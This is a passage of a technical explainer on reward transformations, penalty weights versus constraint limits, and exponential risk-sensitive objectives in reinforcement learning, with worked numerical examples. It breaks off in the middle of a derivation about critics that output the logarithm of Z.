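# Reward transformations and constraint penalties in reinforcement learning: how to choose them and what they do to training

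## Rewards, policy gradients and constraints: the background and a worked example

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A walking robot might earn reward for each metre it covers, and a language model might earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Designers often change this reward before training starts. They may apply a function such as an exponential, which makes high scores count for much more than middling ones. They may also subtract a penalty whenever the system breaks a limit, such as a maximum joint speed or answer length. Both changes can alter which behaviour earns the most reward, and both alter the course of training because the rewards set the size of each learning step.

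### Policies, returns and advantages

The usual mathematical description of a task is a Markov decision process. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probabilities of the starting states. At every step the learner, or agent, observes the state and takes an action, then the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), though it is often simpler to treat a whole answer as a single action.

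A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many formulations discount later rewards by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1, so that the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return over many episodes. The aim of training is to find a policy that maximizes J(π).

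Return alone is a poor guide to whether an action was a good one, since a mediocre action in an easy situation can bring more than an excellent one in a hard situation. The advantage corrects for this. It is the expected return after taking a particular action in a state, minus the expected return of the policy from that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards, and V(s) is the expected return if the policy chooses that first action too. If the policy averages a return of 10 from some state and one action there leads to an average of 12, that action has an advantage of 2. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities, so if one action the policy might take has a positive advantage, another must have a negative one. In practice nobody knows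 V(s) exactly, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict it.

### From advantages to updates

A policy gradient method tends to raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and to lower the probability of the rest. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the formula for episodes of finite length:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t A(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

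Here θ is the parameters of the policy network, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and E is an average over episodes generated by the current policy. The last factor, ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), is the direction that makes the action taken more likely. The size of the advantage determines how far the parameters move along that direction, and a negative advantage moves them the opposite way.

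The expected return is an average over all possible episodes, each weighted by its probability p. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the gradient of the expected return is also an average over episodes, which sampling can estimate. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the starting state, the transitions and the policy's choices. Only the terms for the policy's choices depend on θ, so the others drop out of the gradient. Subtracting a baseline V(s) from the return doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy, though Lee notes that a bad one may not.

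The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so the reward can jump, flatten out or be simply pass or fail. A reward curve affects training through the values it gives to sampled actions, so its slope matters only through the gaps it creates between those values.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is one of two algorithms that come up often in work on reward design. It reuses each batch of samples for several updates and multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. It clips that ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to move the probability any further on the same batch. Lee adds that the probability can still move further, and that clipping does not guarantee safe behaviour.

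Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training language models, where the critic is typically as large as the policy and therefore expensive. The algorithm samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards with each other. In the notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the advantage of answer i is

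A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. This is group standardisation. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, and since that advantage depends entirely on the other answers in the group, GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt than PPO does, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A group whose rewards are all equal carries no information, because every difference from the mean is zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) deals with this by using a variant of the algorithm that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

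### Changes of reward that keep the best policy

Some changes to the reward do not change the best policy. The classic paper *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that this is true of multiplying the reward by a positive number, adding to each transition's reward the difference in some potential between the two states, or doing both.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy has the highest return, but it can change training. With the plain policy gradient and a fixed learning rate, rewards ten times as large make the advantages and steps ten times as large. Group standardisation cancels this factor.

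For potential-based shaping the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state, perhaps a higher one the closer the state is to a goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of T steps nearly all of these terms cancel, because the potential that the agent gains on arriving in a state it gives back on leaving. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes out what remains:

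shaped return = original return + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The policy does not affect the starting state s_0. The term for the final state vanishes in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to remove this term, normally by setting Φ to zero in every terminal state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites work by Grześ showing that a learner can otherwise settle on a different solution. When the final term vanishes, the expected return of every policy shifts by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes explicit that the shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best.

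The cancellation also prevents a well-known failure. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for progress towards a goal and ended up riding in circles. If the reward had been a difference of potentials, the agent would have lost as much reward by moving away from the goal as it had gained by moving towards it.

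Adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes from a given state have the same length, because every policy then collects the constant equally often. If some behaviour can end the episode sooner, a positive constant favours staying and a negative one favours ending the episode, which can change the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a task with a fixed reward per step until the agent reaches a goal. If that reward is negative, the agent learns to reach the goal quickly, but if a constant raises it to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal. The potential formula also explains this. Adding a constant c per step is equivalent to using a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, which breaks the rule that terminal states must have zero potential.

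Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other transformation may lead to a worse policy unless we make further assumptions about the task. Bahrpeyma interprets this to mean only that no other form is safe for all possible dynamics, and reviews several constructions that are safe under extra assumptions.

Exponentiation is not on the safe list because it can reverse the order of uncertain rewards, although it keeps the order of certain ones. For example, an even chance of 0 or 1.9 has a lower average than a sure 1, but a higher average once the rewards are exponentiated. Penalties are not on the list either, because they are meant to reduce the reward of some policies more than others.

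Changes on the safe list can still affect training in practice. Bahrpeyma reports an experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which shifting the potential by a constant improved training with deep networks, although the shift does nothing of interest in the idealised theory. The theorem concerns where the optimum lies, and a finite training run with an approximate critic may respond to changes that do not move the optimum.

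### Costs, limits and penalties

A limit needs its own bookkeeping. In a constrained Markov decision process the agent receives, besides the reward, a cost that measures violation. Achiam defines the expected cost J_C(π) in the same way as the expected return J_R(π), with the cost in place of the reward. The constrained problem is then

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. There may be several costs, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy has to meet them all.

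The limit applies to an average, so a policy can far exceed it in some episodes if its costs are low enough in others. Where that is unacceptable, designers can instead constrain, for example, the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, or the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes.

The simplest way to include a cost in ordinary training is to subtract it, so that the reward becomes score − λ × cost, where λ is a fixed penalty weight. A Lagrangian method instead treats λ as a multiplier and adjusts it during training in response to the measured cost. Achiam objects to the fixed weight, arguing that no one can work out the right λ from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. If λ is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The example below is small enough that we can see the right range for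 λ in advance, which we can't do in a real task.

### One choice among three actions

A hypothetical delivery robot chooses one of three ways of driving in each episode. The score measures how much it delivers, and the cost measures how roughly it treats the cargo. Each way of driving always produces the same score and cost, and the reward is score − λ × cost.

| Action | Score | Cost | Reward at λ = 4 | Advantage under a uniform policy | Probability after one update |
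|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Brisk | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Reckless | 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.73 | 0.26 |

Without a penalty, reckless driving is the best action. With a penalty weight of λ, brisk driving earns 2 − 0.2λ, which beats the careful action's 1 when λ is below 5 and the reckless action's 4 − λ when λ is above 2.5, so brisk is the best action for any λ between 2.5 and 5. These two thresholds are the ratios of added score to added cost. Going from careful to brisk adds 1 point of score and 0.2 of cost, or 5 points per unit of cost, and going from brisk to reckless adds 2 points and 0.8 of cost, or 2.5 per unit. The line through the three pairs of cost and score is the trade-off frontier, the best achievable return at each level of cost. The best action for a given λ is at the point where the frontier's slope falls from above λ to below it.

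The constrained version with d = 0.2 has the same answer. Always driving briskly has a cost of exactly 0.2 and scores 2. Driving carefully four times out of five and recklessly the fifth time is also feasible, with an average cost of 0.2, but scores only 1.6.

The first update at λ = 4 starts from a uniform policy, which takes each action with probability one third. Its average reward is (1 + 1.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.73, and subtracting this from the three rewards gives the advantages in the table. If the policy stores one adjustable number per action and makes each probability proportional to the exponential of that number, the gradient for each number is the action's probability times its advantage: 0.09 for careful, 0.16 for brisk and −0.24 for reckless. A step with learning rate 1 produces the probabilities in the last column. The average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.82 and the average cost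 falls from 0.40 to 0.33, but the policy is still infeasible for d = 0.2.

With λ = 0, the advantages would have been −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67, and the same step would have pushed the policy towards reckless driving.

At λ = 4 careful driving also gains probability at first, because it is better than the current average, although brisk driving is the best action throughout. If the same updates continue, the probability of careful driving peaks at 0.37 after the second update. It then falls, even though its advantage is still positive, because the number stored for brisk driving rises faster and the three probabilities must sum to 1. After six updates reckless driving is down to 0.09, while careful driving is back at its starting value of 0.33. The difference in advantage between careful and brisk driving is small. In a policy that never drove recklessly and chose the other two equally often,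 their advantages would be only −0.1 and +0.1. The policy therefore learns to avoid reckless driving much faster than it learns to prefer brisk driving to careful driving.

Group standardisation changes this pattern. In a group with one sample of each action, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.52 gives advantages of 0.51, 0.89 and −1.40. In a group split evenly between careful and brisk, standardisation turns the gap of 0.2 into advantages of −1 and +1, the same values a much larger gap would give.

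In a real version of this problem, the designer first has to decide whether the cost is a limit or something to weigh against the score, and then which transformation to apply to each. The designer next chooses the rule for combining them, the weight λ and the scale of the rewards passed to the optimiser. After training, the designer still has to measure whether the policy meets the limit.

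## Deciding whether a requirement should be a penalty or a limit

Whether to use a penalty or a limit depends on why the delivery robot's operator objects to rough driving. If every unit of cost ruins goods worth 4 points of score, a penalty is right, because the operator wants to maximise exactly score − 4 × cost. If a contract caps the average cost at 0.2, the requirement should be a limit, because extra deliveries cannot make up for going over the cap.

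Work on language models has examples of both. *LACONIC* (2026) starts from a limit on the average number of tokens per answer, which the designer sets according to the speed and computing resources that deployment requires. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) describes a controller that decides how many answers to sample from a language model and is trained with fixed penalties for the number of samples and sampling rounds. The paper interprets the penalty weights as multipliers for limits on computation and delay, but leaves training to meet a prescribed budget for future work.

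Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They write about deep learning in general, and their experiments are in supervised learning, so the argument needs some adjustment before it applies to reinforcement learning.

### The argument against fixed penalties

A fixed penalty replaces the problem "minimise f while keeping g at or below ε" with "minimise f + c × g", where c is the penalty weight. There may be no c that gives both problems the same solution. Ramirez and colleagues use the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. On this range cos x falls and sin x rises as x grows, so the solution is the largest x that the limit allows, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x is about 0.52 and cos x is about 0.87.

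The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative for every x from 0 up to π/2, so the function is concave and its minimum is at one of the ends. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 exceeds the limit. If c equals 1, both ends are minima. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x = 0 and none of the allowance is used.

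Optimisation theory suggests setting c to the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, which is ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58 for ε = 0.5. With this weight, the penalised curve has zero slope at the correct x, but that point is the curve's maximum. The penalised value there is 1.15, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at x = π/2, so the correct x has the worst penalised value of all.

A plot of cos x against sin x is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum of the two amounts to moving a straight line outwards from the origin until it first touches the curve, and here it always touches at an end. In general, a fixed weight can only reach points on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, so it misses any solution in a dent. Designers can't easily check for a dent, because they would need to know the curve near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem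 first. A convex problem has no dents, so a fixed weight works if the designer knows the right one. This critique does not cover penalties that apply only to the excess over the limit, although *CSPO* (2026) points out that smooth penalties of this kind typically need an unboundedly large weight to be exact.

Tuning the penalty weight c can also take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, with the requirement that at most 50% of its weights stay active. They searched for c by bisection, training the network in full each time. The first two runs, at c = 0.001 and c = 1, left 84.5% and 25.3% of the weights active. Five more runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. They report that a constrained method can do this in a single run. The experiment is good evidence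 that tuning can take many runs, but weak evidence that it harms accuracy, because training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven. Three of the first six runs met the 50% limit, starting with the second, so a designer who only needed the network to fit in memory could have stopped there.

Their other experiment does show a loss of performance. A linear classifier had to separate 400 points while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The weight that came closest to the target, 2.15, gave an average of 75% and an accuracy of 74%. A Lagrangian method reached 70% with an accuracy of 84%, and did so for 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid. Its multiplier settled at 1.83, between the tested weights of 1 and 2.15. The authors accept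 that a finer search in that gap may well find a fixed weight that hits the target. The experiment therefore shows that the result is very sensitive to the weight, but does not settle whether a correct weight exists.

The last objection to a fixed penalty is that it makes the designer less accountable, because the required level no longer appears anywhere in the problem. Lowering the penalty c relaxes the requirement but looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising the limit ε is a visible change that other people can question. A designer who trains with a fixed penalty can reduce this problem by stating a limit in advance and rejecting any policy that exceeds it. Stated limits can change too, but readers can see them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) required a correctness level of 75% from its smallest language model, 90% from a larger one and 95% from the largest,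 because too strict a threshold can be impossible to meet.

### Why a correct weight exists in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning policy can randomise, which the cosine example does not allow. Suppose x is π/2 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The average of sin x is then ε, and the average of cos x is 1 − ε. When ε = 0.5, the average of cos x is 0.5, well below the 0.87 of the best single x.

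If an agent tosses a coin before each episode to choose between two policies, its expected return and expected cost are weighted averages of theirs. Varying the coin's bias achieves every point on the straight line between the two policies' results, so the trade-off frontier is concave. A single policy that randomises its actions within each state can achieve the same results without the coin, because it can visit states and take actions with the same overall frequencies.

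In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues turned this into a theorem about λ. For any λ ≥ 0, define

D(λ) = max over π of [ J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d) ]

For a feasible policy, the part after the minus sign is zero or negative, so D(λ) cannot be lower than the best feasible return. The duality gap is the lowest value of D(λ) minus that return. By the theorem, the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The best feasible policy then also maximises the penalised return for some λ. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the result goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

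The result does not cover every variant of the problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the policy must perform well under the worst of several possible transition models and the duality gap is not zero.

### Why the correct weight is not enough

Suppose the contract caps the delivery robot's average cost at d = 0.1 instead of 0.2. The best feasible policy then mixes careful and brisk driving equally, for a score of 1.5 and a cost of 0.1. A fixed weight leads to the following optimal policies:

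| Penalty weight | Optimal policy | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 2.5 | Reckless | 4 | 1 |
| λ = 2.5 | Any mix of brisk and reckless | 2 to 4 | 0.2 to 1 |
| λ between 2.5 and 5 | Brisk | 2 | 0.2 |
| λ = 5 | Any mix of careful and brisk | 1 to 2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| λ above 5 | Careful | 1 | 0 |

The duality gap is zero, as the theorem states. D(λ) is 1.6 at λ = 4, 1.5 at λ = 5 and 1.6 at λ = 6, and its minimum of 1.5 equals the best feasible score. But at λ = 5, careful and brisk driving both earn a reward of 1 after the penalty, so the equal mix ties with every other mix of the two, including those that break the limit. Any other fixed weight gives a cost of either 0 or at least 0.2.

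At λ = 5, training removes reckless driving, which earns −1, and then stops at whatever mix of the other two it has reached. An exact policy gradient that starts from equal probabilities keeps careful and brisk driving equally likely by symmetry, so it reaches the right cost by luck. If brisk driving starts out more likely than careful, its lead grows while any reckless driving remains, and the final cost is above 0.1. The result is also very sensitive to small errors in λ. At λ = 4.9, brisk driving earns 1.02 against 1 for careful, so with enough training the policy ends up always driving briskly. Group standardisation speeds this up because it magnifies small gaps in reward.

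*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) gives an example with the same structure. The best policy that satisfies the constraint takes a rewarding but unsafe action with probability 0.1. This policy is optimal only when the penalty is 10, and at that penalty every policy is equally good, from never taking the unsafe action to always taking it.

Szepesvári's essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why this happens. Once λ is fixed, the penalised task is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy if its states and actions are finite. So when only a randomised policy can solve the constrained problem, a policy can maximise the penalised reward without solving it. The essay compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well on average,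 but only the equal mix can't be exploited if the opponent changes strategy. In this comparison λ corresponds to the opponent, which is why methods that keep adjusting λ can do better than those that fix it.

More broadly, the essay challenges Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a wider class of problems, including constrained ones, cannot be formulated with a reward that depends only on the state and action and stays the same over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out the conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold.

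A limit of d = 0 avoids the tie, because careful driving is then the only feasible action and any λ above 5 selects it. Massiani and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic systems in which the agent can avoid failure from every starting state. Above some finite penalty, every optimal policy of the penalised task is safe and earns as much as any safe policy can. They assume that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within at most T steps. Their formula for a sufficient penalty contains the factor 1/γ^T, because discounting shrinks future penalties. With T = 100, this factor is about 2.7 for γ = 0.99 but about 38,000 for γ = 0.9. A penalty far above the threshold doesn't change the optimum but can hinder exploration, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

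A bonus for randomness also breaks the tie. If the designer adds 0.1 times the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices) to the robot's reward, the optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/0.1). That policy's cost is 0.18 at λ = 4, 0.10 at λ = 5 and 0.02 at λ = 6, so the designer can match a limit between 0 and 0.2 with a fixed weight. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves an equivalence of this kind for a strictly concave objective, which has only one best policy at each weight. The designer still has to find the weight, and is now maximising a sum of score and randomness.

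### When the policy cannot mix freely

The zero-gap theorem assumes that any randomised policy is available, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap is small if the network can approximate every policy closely. Their bound on the gap is proportional to the approximation error and to 1/(1 − γ). They also warn that most networks in the literature don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a policy that draws a driving speed from a single bell curve cannot alternate between slow and fast without often choosing speeds in between.

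They tested a restricted policy class on a grid where an agent must reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. They made the policy coarser by merging grid cells, so the agent had to act the same way in all the cells that were merged together. The gap grew as the policy became coarser, and with very coarse policies the agent failed to learn the task.

A small change to the delivery example makes it fail in the same way as the cosine problem. Suppose the robot must always drive the same way, d = 0.2, and brisk driving scores 1.5 instead of 2. Brisk driving is then the best feasible choice, but it beats careful driving only if λ is below 2.5 and reckless driving only if λ is above 3.125, so no fixed weight selects it. If the robot could randomise, it would drive recklessly one time in five and carefully otherwise, for an average score of 1.6 at the same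 average cost as brisk driving.

There can be good reasons to forbid randomised policies. Szepesvári points out that random behaviour is hard to explain and account for in applications such as autonomous driving. But forbidding them also makes the problem computationally harder. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

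### Experiments with fixed weights, and the case for them

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) compared fixed penalty weights with an adaptive one on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. The same fixed weight, λ = 0.1, had very different effects across robots. Swimmer still used 32.8% torque. HalfCheetah's torque fell to 13.9%, but its reward dropped from 2,990 to −0.4. Ant's torque fell to 16.6%, and it kept about three quarters of its reward. None of the four fixed weights met the limit on Humanoid, though the paper tested none between 0.1 and 100. On Walker2d, the unpenalised policy already met the limit, with 24.6% torque and a reward of 3,364, while the adaptive method finished slightly over it, with 25.2% torque and a reward of only 592.

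*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in each of its environments. In the navigation task CarGoal, none of them, not even the smallest, let the agent keep as much return as the paper's rule required. Weights do not transfer well between tasks, so a designer who uses a fixed weight should expect to search for a new one for each task.

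Other results favour penalties. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained robots to navigate around obstacles and tested them in an unfamiliar environment. PPO with their penalty reached 7.7 goals on average with a cost of 17.9, while a Lagrangian version of PPO reached 2.5 goals with a cost of 18.2. However, their penalty used hand-written rules about which actions are dangerous near obstacles, while the Lagrangian version learned only from collisions. PPO with a plain collision penalty reached more goals than the Lagrangian version (6.4) but was less safe (a cost of 25.5).

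Marchesini and colleagues also argue that a penalty is simpler because it needs no separate estimate of future costs. These estimates can cause problems. *SafeDreamer* (2023), for example, attributes the weak results of Lagrangian methods at low cost limits to errors in the critic. But a limit does not always require a second critic. Tessler and colleagues trained a single critic on the penalised reward while adjusting λ, and GRPO has no critic.

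Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty may describe the problem better when the quantity is a preference, a regulariser or a proxy with no clear threshold. They also concede that fixed penalties fit standard training software and often give adequate results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, although its computing overhead was only about 5% in one of their experiments and under 2% in another. A model that meets a limit on its training data may also miss it on new data, whether it was trained with a constraint or a penalty. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, for example, reports that its models met their thresholds in training but shifted slightly on test data.

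Neither a penalty nor a limit helps much if the designer constrains the wrong quantity. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tuned language models on example answers while limiting the average violation. Neither tightening that limit nor using larger fixed penalties removed the long tail of large violations, but limiting the violation on each sample reduced it.

### A decision rule

- If a better score can make up for more of the cost, use a fixed penalty. Set λ to the acceptable exchange rate between them where one is known, and otherwise compare a few weights and choose among the results.
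- If some level of cost is unacceptable whatever the score, state it as a limit in the units of the cost, and start with a method that adjusts λ. A search over fixed weights is reasonable if runs are cheap and a somewhat lower cost than necessary does no harm.
- If the limit is zero and the agent can always avoid a violation, a large enough fixed penalty can work.
- If the requirement applies to every episode or answer, write the limit that way instead of as an average.

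## Exponentiating the objective

Once the limits are set, the designer can choose a curve for the score. An exponential suits tasks where one outstanding result is worth more than many good ones. Putting a minus sign in the exponent makes the lowest scores count most, which suits tasks where rare failures do serious harm. However, "exponentiating the reward" can mean two operations, and they can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

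### Each step or the whole return

Suppose one policy earns rewards of 1 and 1 over two steps, and another earns 0 and 1.9. The first has the higher return, 2 against 1.9. If the designer exponentiates each step's reward and adds up the results, the first policy scores e + e = 5.44 and the second scores 1 + e^1.9 = 7.69, so the second ranks higher. If the designer exponentiates the whole return instead, the first policy stays ahead, 7.39 to 6.69, because a larger number always has a larger exponential.

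Exponentiating the reward at each step also gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode. A reward of 0 becomes 1, and a reward of -1 becomes 0.37. An agent that should reach a goal quickly may then get a higher return by avoiding it, as it may when a positive constant is added to the reward at every step.

It is easy to write code that exponentiates each step's reward instead of the return, by transforming the rewards before passing them to an ordinary algorithm. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, warn that this produces a "fundamentally different performance criterion" from the exponential of the return. The two are equivalent only when an episode has a single reward, as when a language model receives one score for a complete answer. Exponentiating a score and then subtracting a penalty also differs from exponentiating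 the penalised score. Rewards such as exp(−error²), common in robotics, also contain an exponential, but they are bounded and flatten differences between large errors.

### The entropic objective

The usual way to exponentiate a whole return R is the entropic objective:

J_β(π) = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

The logarithm and the division by β bring the result back to the units of the return, so β affects a policy's value only when its returns vary. A policy that always earns 5 has a value of 5 for every β.

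An expansion for small β shows how. The exponential exp(βR) is approximately 1 + βR + β²R²/2, and its average is 1 + βm + β²E[R²]/2, where m is the mean return. Since log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2, the logarithm of that average is about βm + β²(E[R²] − m²)/2. The difference in brackets is the variance of the return. Dividing by β gives

J_β ≈ mean + (β/2) × variance

This is exact if returns are normally distributed. A positive β adds a bonus for variable returns, so the agent seeks risk, while a negative β makes it avoid risk. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) traces the use of this criterion in Markov decision processes to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson.

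The earlier gamble, an even chance of 0 or 1.9, is worth 1.35 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = −1. The agent prefers it to a certain reward of 1 once β exceeds only about 0.11. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 10, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the returns. The useful quantity is βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the return.

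There is a second way to write the objective, which Noorani and colleagues use to argue that a negative β makes policies robust. Let p be the distribution of episodes that the policy produces and q any other distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), measures how far q departs from p and is zero when they are equal. For negative β,

J_β = min over q of [ E_q[R] + KL(q‖p)/|β| ]

The agent therefore prepares for unfavourable conditions, though the divergence term limits how far they can differ from the training environment. If the distribution of episodes at deployment diverges from the training distribution by at most ε, the average return at deployment is at least J_β − ε/|β|. For positive β, the minimum becomes a maximum and the divergence term changes sign. The agent then plans as though chance will tend to favour it, which is a poor assumption for a robot that must work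 reliably.

### The gradient and its sample weights

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its argument divided by the argument. Applying the same log-probability identity as for the ordinary policy gradient gives

∇J_β = (1/β) E[ w × Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ], with w = exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)]

The weights w average to 1, so subtracting 1 from each leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The quantity (w − 1)/β then replaces the advantage, and as β approaches zero it becomes R − m, the return minus its mean. Some algorithms leave out the factor 1/β and use w − 1.

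For positive β, w − 1 is never below −1 but has no fixed upper limit. The update therefore gives the best episodes a large positive weight and gives mediocre and terrible ones almost the same weight. In the delivery example with λ = 4 and a uniform policy, setting β = 5 makes w − 1 equal to −0.19 for careful driving, 1.19 for brisk and −0.99 for reckless. Careful driving therefore loses probability from the start, whereas it gained probability at first under the ordinary update.

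Concentrating on the best episodes leaves fewer samples to average over. A standard measure of this is the effective share of samples, (E[w])²/E[w²], which is 1 if all weights are equal and falls as a few samples take most of the weight. For normally distributed returns, E[exp(βR)] is exp(βm + β²σ²/2) and E[exp(2βR)] is exp(2βm + 2β²σ²). Dividing the square of the first by the second gives

effective share = exp(−β²σ²)

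The table below applies this to a batch of 64 episodes. The last column compares how many samples the gradient estimate needs for a given relative accuracy, assuming a simple policy whose returns are normally distributed and whose only trainable parameter is the mean return.

| βσ | Effective share | Effective samples out of 64 | Samples needed, relative to the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
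| 0 | 100% | 64 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 50 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 37% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.2 | 114 |

At βσ = 2, a single episode can determine the direction of an update. At βσ = 3, the share is about 0.01%, and the episodes that dominate the true average are usually missing from the batch. Training may then look stable for many updates and jump when one of those episodes appears. A reasonable start is to measure σ on the initial policy, keep |β| at or below 1/σ, and measure σ again as training proceeds, since it changes. If returns have a long upper tail, β should be smaller than the formula suggests.

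### Why the critic overflows

Tasks with many steps usually need a critic, for which the exponential causes a separate numerical problem. An ordinary critic learns from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action to the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. The entropic version has a logarithm around that average. A single sampled next state gives a biased estimate because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average.

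Exponentiating both sides removes the logarithm. If Z = exp(β × value), then

Z(s, a) = exp(βr) × E[Z(s′)]

This is the exponential Bellman equation. Samples now give unbiased estimates, but rewards multiply along the episode instead of adding, so the range of Z is enormous. If an agent balances a pole for 200 steps at a reward of 1 per step without discounting, Z is about 7 × 10^86 at β = 1 and about 10^−87 at β = −1. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, the first overflows because the maximum is about 3 × 10^38, and the second rounds to zero.

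Granados and Pacheco demonstrated the problem on CartPole, a simulated task of this kind. They trained a network to predict Z at β values of −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, for 200,000 steps each, and a standard critic to predict ordinary returns. With negative β, the predictions and gradients were almost zero. With positive β, they were orders of magnitude larger than the standard critic's, and the gradients exploded. Training produced an optimal policy at only one of the four β values. Because CartPole's dynamics are deterministic, attitude to risk should barely matter, which suggests that the failures were numerical.

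Their remedy is to let the network output the logarithm of Z. Write x for that output and y for its target, which is βr plus the output for the next state. The gradient of the squared error between e^x and e^y contains the factor e^x(e^x − e^y), which equals

e^(x + max(x, y)) × f(x, y)

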